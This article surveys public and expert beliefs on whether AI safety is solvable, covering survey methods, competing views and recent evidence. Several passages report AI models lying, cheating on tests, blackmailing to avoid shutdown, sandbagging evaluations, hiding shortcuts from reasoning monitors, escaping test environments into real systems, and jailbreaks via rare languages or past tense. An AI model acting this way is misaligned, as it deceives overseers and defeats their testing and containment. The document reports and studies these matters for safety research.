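# Public and expert beliefs about whether AI safety is technically solvable

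## What it can mean to say that AI safety is solvable

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through error, misuse or behaviour that nobody intended. In the technical part of this work, researchers change how they design and train a system, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. The rest concerns laws, company policies and agreements between countries. To call AI safety technically solvable is to say that technical methods can make even very capable systems safe. Researchers disagree about whether that is true. Pollsters have begun to collect the public's opinions too, but few polls ask whether a reliable method exists today, so most of the evidence on public belief is indirect.

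Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Three terms help to pull those questions apart.

### Alignment, control and tractability

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with input from more than 100 experts, treats alignment as a propensity, meaning that an aligned system tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Whose intentions count depends on the context. For example, a system that helps a user commit fraud is aligned with that user but with few other people.

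Control is people's ability to limit, correct or stop a system, whatever it is inclined to do. A bank relies on something like alignment when it hires an honest cashier, and on something like control when it counts the till every night. Either can exist without the other. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system may behave well on the whole and still fail to stop when ordered to mid-task, so they want developers to test separately whether people can interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs. Conversely, a badly aligned system might do little damage if its operators confine it to a few harmless tasks and give it no internet access.

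In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even people who write at length about losing control of AI often don't define control. They note that control comes in degrees and depends on who holds it and at what level. For example, a company may have firm control of its model while its customers have none. Official definitions also differ. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the international report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that ignores its operators for an afternoon until an engineer cuts the power arguably meets the European definition but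 falls far short of the international one.

Tractability is about effort: how much closer to a solution would extra work bring us? The term comes from people who try to work out which problems charities should fund. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for that community, Holden Karnofsky devised the underlying framework around 2013 and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into formulas the following year. His formula for this part was

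tractability = (% of the problem solved) ÷ (% increase in resources)

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives a more convenient measure of tractability, the fraction of a problem that a doubling of resources would be expected to solve. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each doubling of spending on alignment research would solve a tenth of the problem. Many funders would welcome the progress from the first doubling, but solving the whole problem would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original budget (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024). So the claim that more research would help is separate from the claim that research will solve the problem. Conversely, extra money may do little for a problem that certainly has a solution, for instance if researchers have to wait for more capable systems before they can test their ideas.

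### Four questions in one

"Can AI be made safe?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Does a reliable method exist today?
2. Could one exist in principle?
3. Will someone find it before it is needed?
4. Will developers use it?

Whether AI safety is solvable depends on which systems are meant, because a yes for current chatbots doesn't imply a yes for later systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for staff at the AI company Anthropic, also describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". These claims are consistent if the hard part is aligning systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, similarly told the AI news outlet Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

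Leike also distinguishes whether alignment is solved now from whether it can be solved in principle. His January 2026 post is titled *Alignment is not solved* and subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Readers could get opposite impressions of his view depending on which of the two they read.

Timing matters because a method can arrive too late. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith roughly defines a solution as being able to build AI agents far more capable than people and safely get their main benefits, without having lost control along the way. He concedes that a developer could achieve this and still not prevent disaster, because a dangerous system had already escaped elsewhere or because less careful rivals held most of the power. How long researchers have depends on how fast AI improves. Two people who agree on every technical point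 may still disagree about whether safety can be solved in time, because one expects superhuman systems in two years and the other in thirty.

The fourth question is whether companies will use safety methods. Making AI safe takes extra time and money, which people in the field call the alignment tax. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor cited by Transformer, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation. He is optimistic on the second question and somewhat pessimistic on the fourth, and a poll with a single yes-or-no item could not record both views.

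An imaginary respondent shows how far the answers can spread. She is a retired engineer who follows the news about AI. Does a reliable method exist today? No, she says, not for the systems that worry her. Could one exist? Almost certainly, and she puts it at 95%, since engineers have tamed dangerous machines before. Will someone find it in time, supposing it can exist? That looks to her like a coin toss, 50%. And if someone does find it, will the developers who matter use it? Only if the law makes them, she thinks, and she gives that 40%. Her chance that a method is possible, arrives in time and goes into use is then

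0.95 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.19

or about one in five. Ask her whether AI safety is solvable and she can honestly say yes, because she is 95% sure that a solution exists. She can also honestly say no, because she doesn't expect to see one at work. Nor does the remaining 81% stand for her chance of catastrophe. It includes futures in which nobody builds the dangerous systems at all (Carlsmith calls this avoiding the problem) and futures in which they turn out to be harmless anyway.

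### What three survey wordings ask

Real surveys rarely separate these questions. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) lists the survey items that the Sentience Institute, a research group, put to American adults, including the statement "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems." Because it is in the future tense, the statement is mainly about whether people will gain control in time. Agreeing with it also implies that control is possible in principle, but not that people have it now. The statement doesn't specify how people would keep control, so a respondent may have in mind engineering, laws or a shutdown switch.

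The same survey also asked people whether they trust that an AI's creators can control "all current and future versions" of it. This question is about the companies rather than humanity, and it covers present and future systems together. Because of the word "all", someone who thinks developers have firm control of present systems but will lose control of later ones has to answer no, as does someone who thinks they have no control now. The word "trust" makes the answers even harder to interpret, because it invites people to judge the companies' character, while the rest of the question is about their ability. A neighbouring item, on whether people trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", is a closer measure of whether people think developers would use a safe method.

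The third wording comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which asked AI experts to rate their agreement, on a five-point scale, with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." The statement is about control and barely about alignment. It names only one method, the off switch. The present tense implies that this method already exists, and "always" extends the claim to every future system. A researcher could disagree with the statement and still expect alignment to succeed, in which case the switch would seldom matter, or agree with it while thinking alignment hopeless. Treating the answers as a measure of belief in solvability would misread both views.

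### How to read the percentages

Pollsters estimate the views of millions of people from a sample of about a thousand, which works if the sample resembles the population. Samples seldom match the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If people over 65 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts double. Pauketat and colleagues weighted the answers of 1,099 adults to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They used raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the sample matches on all of them. Weighting reduces precision slightly, and their 1,099 answers carried about as much information as 1,082 unweighted ones. It also corrects only for traits that pollsters have measured. The Sentience Institute found its respondents through commercial survey panels, whose members may be more at ease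 with technology than other people of the same age and education.

Even a perfectly random sample is subject to luck. The usual margin of error is the range within which about 95 of every 100 such samples would land around the true figure. For a share p in a sample of n people it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, p(1 − p)/n is 0.00025 and its square root is about 0.0158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or roughly 3 percentage points either way, so if a poll reports 52%, the true figure could be 49% or 55%. The margin doubles to about 6 points for a subgroup of 250 people, and it is a little over 4 points for the difference between two polls of 1,000. These margins don't account for badly worded questions or for people who refused to take part.

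Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Pauketat and colleagues included two items that can reveal it, one beginning "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the other identical except for "oppose". If, for example, 70% of a sample agreed with the first and 45% with the second, the total would be 115%, so at least 15% must have agreed with both. The statements about humanity and about turning AIs off are both optimistic, so this bias would make people look more confident about control than they are. It would also make people look more frightened than they are when they respond to a statement such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction", from the same Sentience Institute survey.

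How a survey treats "don't know" answers can change a result by more than the margin of error. In a 2018 survey of American adults by GovAI, a research centre on the governance of AI, 667 people saw the statement that AI "is a technology that requires careful management". GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* shows that 84% agreed totally or tended to agree, while 11% said they didn't know. Excluding that 11% raises agreement to 84 ÷ 89, or about 95%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes everyone asked and the second describes everyone with an opinion. Pauketat and colleagues use both bases within one survey. For agree-or-disagree statements they count only people who had an opinion, and for yes-or-no questions they count everyone, including those who were not sure. Their figure for the statement about humanity therefore can't be compared directly with their figure for the question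 about creators. Leaving out "don't know" answers also makes the public look more decided than it is, and on a problem that divides specialists, "don't know" may be the most sensible answer a member of the public can give.

### Who counts as an expert

"Experts" can mean at least four groups of people. AI researchers at large are those who publish or work in machine learning, whatever their speciality, and surveys usually find them through the author lists of big conferences. Many have never worked on safety, and Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's comparison that a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. Safety researchers, a much smaller group, know the literature on alignment and control, but most of them presumably chose the field because they already thought the problem serious. Views on solvability can also lead people to leave the field.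 Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he quit his safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough, so a later poll of working safety researchers would miss optimists like him.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to the official panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. Nomination by governments brings in a wider range of countries than a conference list does. But the panel gave technical comments on a shared text and did not vote, so its work does not show what share of members think control is achievable. Company staff have seen unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders have not, but they also work for firms that sell the product. The groups overlap (Leike is both a safety researcher and an Anthropic employee), and a headline about what "experts" believe means little unless readers know which experts answered.

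It is hard to get experts to answer surveys. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded, a rate of about 10%, which he describes as in line with similar surveys. About 9% of respondents, at most ten or so people, were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The formula above would give a margin of error of about 9 points for 111 people, but it assumes a random sample, and these respondents were self-selected. Field warns that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

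Differences in response rates could change a survey's result substantially. Suppose 40% of all AI researchers worry about losing control of AI, and that 15% of the worried answer a survey on the subject, against 7.5% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 researchers, 60 who worry and 45 who don't would respond. The overall response rate of 10.5% would look normal, but 57% of respondents would be worried. Emailing ten times as many people would reduce the margin of error without correcting the bias. Weighting helps less than it does in surveys of the public, because there is no census of AI researchers to weight against, let alone one that records how worried they are.

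## Four views of the gap and what each recommends

People who study AI safety or campaign on it give at least four accounts of how public opinion differs from expert opinion, each with its own advice. On the false-assurance view, people wrongly believe that somebody has already made AI safe, and they would demand limits if they knew better. On the low-salience view, people already doubt that AI is safe but have had no concrete reason to act. On the normal-technology view, speculation feeds public alarm, while most AI researchers worry about ordinary harms. On the tractability view, the problem is unsolved but work can make progress on it, and the public should hear that. These accounts are partly compatible. A campaigner could believe that controlling AI is an unsolved problem and that research would help, and still think that talk of extinction is a poor way to win support.

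### The false-assurance view

On this view, the public makes the mistake of trusting AI the way it trusts aircraft and medicines. Few airline passengers know how regulators certify an aircraft, and few patients read the trials behind a prescription. They trust that somebody competent has checked, and it would be natural to assume the same of AI.

Parts of this argument are easier to find than the whole. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, makes the comparison with medicines in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It reports wide support for drug-style rules with extensive testing before release, and treats that support as a mandate for policymakers. Such rules would shift the burden of proof to developers. For many ordinary products, a regulator has to show a danger before stopping sales, whereas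 a drug company has to show that its medicine is safe before selling it. Under such a rule for superhuman AI, developers would have to wait until scientists agreed that it could be controlled. If no reliable method of control exists, the rule would amount to a ban of unknown length.

About half of the people the institute polled expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. This is evidence against the view that the public has a false sense of security, and the institute doesn't claim that Americans think the safeguards are already in place.

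The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, comes closer to the idea that people would act if they knew. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its case, write that the pace of AI has caught governments and "the voting public flat-footed", and they set out to bring readers up to speed. Their case has five steps:

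1. AI progress will not stop at human ability.
2. Superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
4. Building such systems would therefore be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

The last step gives the public a role, because there would be little point in alarming voters about something no government could prevent. But a person caught unprepared may have no opinion about AI safeguards, rather than a belief in safeguards that don't exist.

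*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a false belief of roughly the right kind. According to the essay, people looking from afar can easily think that plenty of people are working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, when far fewer are. Its author once thought so too. But the outsiders it describes have social media feeds full of worry about AI, and they are hardly typical voters.

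In September 2026 the public got something like the warning that this view calls for. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Fortune). Samuel Marks, who leads a team at the company, added in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, partly because company chiefs called for a slowdown.

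That is some evidence that people react when insiders admit how little they can guarantee, but weaker evidence that people then demand limits. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that safety concerns have taken over the conversation about AI at least once a year since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

### The low-salience view

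In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think that much of the public would tell a pollster that losing control of AI is a serious danger, but then vote on rents and hospital waiting times. The issue has low salience, meaning that people rank it below other problems that matter to them. When salience is low, they argue, officials and lobbyists settle policy among themselves, which in the United States currently favours the technology companies. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree with groups such as MIRI about what to say in public, because they think three years of prominent extinction warnings have produced no mass movement.

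They offer three psychological reasons. The first comes from terror management theory, according to which people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and worldview. A warning that everyone will die may catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss the warning.

The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose some AI ability doubles every four months. After a year it is 8 times its starting level. A person who expects each later year to add as much as the first would predict 22 times the starting level after three years, but it would actually reach 512 times. To that person, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development will feel like fiction even if the arithmetic is right.

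The third is the self-reference effect, by which people take in and remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and although films such as *The Terminator* depict one, Trippenbach and colleagues think these depictions make the subject seem like a matter for superheroes.

They admit that they took these theories from other subjects and have no direct experiment showing that the theories apply to AI. They also address an obvious counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved both opinion and policy. They answer that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many millions of people had lived through the Second World War, so nuclear destruction was close to human experience. This defends the self-reference effect, but the film still weakens the argument from terror management, because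 it reminded a very large audience of death and mobilised people anyway.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. Campaigners would begin with harms that people can picture in their own homes, above all lost jobs and damage to children. Extinction came last in the team's own test of messages. They cite the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose suicide led to a lawsuit and to heavy coverage of AI and suicide in August 2025. Web searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero through years of summits and open letters, and rose only then. The team acknowledges that search counts are a rough guide to public concern.

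They also think AI has become part of a wider grievance. In their view, better-off people tend to trust institutions and are more hopeful about AI, while people with less money see it as one more thing making their lives insecure. A campaign about jobs could draw on that feeling without first persuading anyone about superintelligence.

The second stage is to turn the anger into rules that cover more than the harm that prompted them. The paper lists safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. For example, an agency set up to test what companion chatbots do to teenagers would need inspectors, technical staff and a right to see unreleased models, and it could later use these to look for dangerous capabilities. The paper compares this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, but doesn't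 present it as a forecast. Lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, or companies might persuade people that the concern is a moral panic.

This plan could succeed without changing anyone's mind about whether AI can be controlled. Its authors see that as a strength because they think people are already concerned enough. It would be a drawback if legislators regulated the harms voters complained about but not the one campaigners feared most. The surge of September 2026 also counts somewhat against their diagnosis, because a warning about extinction set it off without anyone first reframing the issue around jobs or children. They could fairly reply that their complaint was about sustained mobilisation, which a surge measured in days doesn't demonstrate.

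### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that MIRI and Trippenbach share. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they argue that this requires no "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they say that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

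They argue that laboratories may invent new methods quickly, but companies take longer to turn those methods into products, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, which leaves time to notice and correct mistakes. They expect people's jobs to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI as machines take over more tasks, so that control stays mainly with people and organisations. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

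They prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society, to nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful models in few hands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues against nonproliferation because it depends on "a single chokepoint". If a government relies on three companies to withhold a model that can write malicious software, one leak defeats the policy, but the leak does less damage if hospitals and banks have already repaired their systems. The essay concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warns that continued neglect may force them into the extraordinary measures it seeks to avoid.

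Other writers apply this picture to public opinion. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate with extreme promises and threats. In their view, this hides the variety of opinion among researchers and may alienate the public by making people feel that the subject has no place for them. They draw on an idea from the sociology of science, that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed. Only about 3% of the AI researchers they surveyed in mid-2024 named existential risk as their greatest worry. They want policymakers and researchers to work on the harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Sinha similarly argues that panic about rogue minds and excitement about superintelligence both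 rest on broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern.

An earlier survey that asked researchers for the probability of human extinction drew similar objections. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven calls such vague notions a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from urgent present harms. Katja Grace, who helped lead the survey, replies that the different concerns together give a general reason to be careful.

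This evidence about researchers is limited in two ways. First, a person's greatest worry is weak evidence of what that person thinks is solved. A researcher could worry most about misinformation, because it is happening now, and also believe that nobody knows how to control a superhuman system. Second, O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers and the public to disagree sharply but found that they largely agreed on the main harms, so their results show no sign that speculation has distorted public concern.

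Events have also made it harder to call loss of control speculative. In the thread that Nolan quotes, Marks points to models from several developers that, without being asked to, broke out of secure test environments and into the systems of real companies. A defender of the normal-technology view could call these security failures and recommend better containment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid progress, doubts that this would be enough. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their theses, including the claims that control without alignment is sufficient and that "speculative" risks can be set aside.

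Narayanan (2026) has since made the argument's condition more explicit in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers. Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones again. In a separate note, Narayanan explains that people stay in control because AI development still depends on them at enough points, and a closed loop would remove those points. Narayanan suggests that regulators should target such loops rather than how much computing power a company uses. The best-known sceptic of superintelligence and many of the people who fear it are therefore now watching for the same event, though they disagree about how likely it is.

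### The research-pays view

Jan Leike's case for optimism rests on what happened at Anthropic during 2025. Early that year, he writes in *Alignment is not solved*, models trained to reason and act on their own lied, cheated on tests and, in staged scenarios, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo. Fairly simple changes to the training data then reduced this behavior. Anthropic tested its models by having one AI system try to get another to misbehave while a third judged the result. The models released that autumn did much better on these tests than those released in May, and blackmail fell to roughly zero.

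Leike doesn't infer that the same fixes will work on a superintelligence. He proposes the smaller goal of building an AI that is about as good at alignment research as its makers and trustworthy enough to do the work. Human experts could check this AI because it would be working in their own field, and it could then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes a step in this direction, in which the company's model Claude found training fixes for ten kinds of measured failure, none of which made the models less capable.

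Researchers already knew how to measure those ten failures. Leike concedes that his team made little progress on tasks where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one, and much alignment research is like that. A reader replied to his post that human science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all make the same one.

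Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research organisation Redwood Research starts out more worried but reaches a similar conclusion. He told Transformer that oversight methods had worked better than he expected, and he has written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy spending on safety.

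Leike's post doesn't say what to tell the public, but a recommendation can be inferred from his argument. If effort changes the outcome, complacency and despair are both mistakes, and an honest message would describe both the difficulty of the problem and the progress on it. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* does this in its opening lines, which call the existing research badly off track and the problem solvable "if we get our act together".

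Scientists at AI companies have a commercial interest in optimism, but by September 2026 several were voicing concerns. Evan Hubinger, who wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, said publicly that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. In his own *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrased Pachocki as saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling if necessary but could not manage the danger alone. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Some people who believe that research is productive now evidently think it also needs more time, which brings their advice closer to that of the Future of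 Life Institute.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six factual questions:

1. Does reliable control exist, and can anyone achieve it? Narayanan and Kapoor need ordinary methods to suffice, at least until AI development becomes a closed loop. Leike needs the problem to be open but manageable, and MIRI doubts that it is manageable in the time available.
2. How many AI researchers think the problem is hard? The claim that a few loud voices distort the debate depends on most of them being less worried.
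3. Does the public believe that AI is under control? The false-assurance view requires many people to say yes, and the low-salience view requires many to say no.
4. Do the public and researchers still differ when pollsters ask both the same question? If they don't, there may be no gap to close.
5. Do people who think that control is lacking want more regulation, more research or neither? Trippenbach and colleagues expect worry alone to change little.
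6. Does telling people that the problem is hard raise their support for action or lower it? The false-assurance view predicts a rise. On the low-salience view the message will mostly fall flat, and on the research-pays view it may breed despair unless people also hear that effort helps.

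## Whether reliable control exists and whether it can be achieved

No developer can yet guarantee that a highly capable AI system will do what people intend, or that people could stop it if it didn't. Experts who assessed the field in 2026 largely agree on this, but they disagree about how much the lack of a guarantee matters and whether research will ever produce one.

### What researchers cannot yet do

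Bengio and colleagues give the fullest list of gaps. One is that developers can't specify exactly what they want. Instead, they train a model towards something they can measure, such as high ratings from human reviewers, which differs slightly from their real aim. In one experiment, training on such feedback made AI systems better at convincing reviewers that their answers were correct, but didn't make the answers correct more often.

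A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where the coin used to be. Nothing in its training had distinguished "get the coin" from "go there", so its success in training was little evidence of which one it had learned.

Safety training may fail in unfamiliar conditions. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people have bypassed the refusals by writing in a language rare in the training data, or just by putting the request in the past tense.

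Researchers can't reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer. Its behaviour arises from billions or trillions of numbers, and it is hard to isolate the ones responsible. Suppose two models both decline to help with a fraud, one because training has made it avoid fraud and the other because it has recognised that it is being tested. Their answers look the same, and researchers can't yet rely on their tools to tell the models apart.

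Tests before a model's release are a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

The most awkward gap may be that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment, and raised the option of failing on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. This problem affects every other item on the list, because developers judge safeguards by testing them.

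Bengio and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the systems they reviewed could not cause a loss of control. Agents still lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably copy themselves to new computers. But their evidence predates December 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. The company blames its operational security and two alignment problems, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task. Although the incidents were small compared with the scenarios Bengio and colleagues describe,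 they involved failures of both alignment and containment.

### Safeguards that work in part

Developers do have safeguards, and several work well within limits. The main ones in the review by Bengio and colleagues are these:

| Safeguard | What it achieves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Keeps a model from learning some dangerous subjects, such as how to make biological weapons | Filters make mistakes, and they do less against narrow behaviours than against broad subjects |
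| Training on human feedback | Makes models much more helpful and less harmful | Rewards answers that please people, including flattering or deceptive ones |
| Training against attacks | Makes a model harder to trick into misbehaving | Attackers still find new tricks |
| Filtering requests and answers | Stops much accidental harm and misuse | Some attacks get through, and the filters need extra computing power |
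| Monitoring written reasoning | Exposes flaws and misleading behaviour | Models can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning |
| Human approval of decisions | Lets a person veto a harmful action | People trust machines too readily and can't keep up with them |
| Sandboxing (cutting an agent off from the outside world) | Limits the damage an agent can do | Also limits the useful work it can do |

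Because each of these safeguards can fail, Bengio and colleagues favour using several at once. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same trick defeats all three, one in ten still does. Real systems lie somewhere in between, and nobody can say where with much confidence. Industries with a long record of managing danger often require a system to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists can't yet offer such numbers for AI. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed specifying a system's purpose, verifying that it works as specified and assessing loss-of-control risk as subjects for research.

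### What developers report about their own models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to inspect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally made this reasoning less informative. In one training run, the company's penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Because the penalty applied to mentioning a shortcut as well as taking one, the model partly learned not to mention them. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

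Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring models even if nobody trains against it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has likewise found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team, which studies the inner workings of models, is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs some of them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Outside auditors have also found gaps in the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

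The same team has moved from trying to fully explain how models work to research that should help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes make it less likely that a complete understanding of neural networks will arrive in time to certify them, but they may make the next few models safer.

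In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The episode suggests that alignment is far from routine even for a leading developer, though OpenAI did find the problem in testing and accepted a delay.

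Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned throughout without the company knowing, and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic seems fairly confident that its models aren't thoroughly misaligned, but much less confident that it could contain one that was. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes or have stronger hidden abilities.

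### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks from AI, including the chance that each would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

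The experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new precautions. If they took "pragmatic" precautions, five risks still exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones is among the 24 risks but not among those five. All 24 stayed above 5%, so the panel's average for this risk is between 5% and 10% even with precautions. The experts were more worried about dangerous capabilities, such as deception and a system's ability to spread itself, which they rated at 21.5% without new precautions (plus or minus about 5 points). That category includes harm from both misaligned systems and malicious people, so the two ratings overlap.

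Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The bar for catastrophe is also lower than it sounds, because a financial crash could cost $100 billion without anyone losing control of an AI system. And the experts were rating harm, not whether control is achievable. The comparison between the scenarios is more useful, because at least 13 of the 24 risks drop to 10% or below once precautions are in place. The experts evidently expect fairly ordinary measures to help, but not to make any of the risks negligible.

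### The case that alignment cannot be solved

Researchers may yet find methods that are missing today. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that they will never find a complete one. The case has three premises:

1. Human intentions and values don't supply a single, stable target for alignment.
2. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in all the conditions it may face.
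3. Even systems that met their targets could harm society through their interactions with one another and with institutions.

People disagree about values, and values change, sometimes under the influence of AI. If years of talking to chatbots made people more willing to let machines make decisions, a later system could count as aligned with values that earlier systems had helped to create. Großmann discusses one answer, from Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, which is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but replies that somebody must then define a fair process.

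This is a serious difficulty for aligning AI with the values of humanity, but less so for preventing most of the failures described above. A developer doesn't need a theory of human values to want a model that doesn't break into other people's computers. Großmann accepts that people can specify narrow targets of this kind and sometimes meet them under restricted conditions.

The argument about guarantees rests on mathematics, much of it from Ayushi Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026). As Großmann summarises them, Agarwal's results concern any alignment property that some systems have and others lack. There are three:

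- For a feed-forward network, in which information passes once from input to output, deciding whether the property holds for every possible input is NP-hard.
- For a system that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, the question is undecidable.
- If the range of possible inputs is open-ended, no finite number of observations can in general certify that the property holds.

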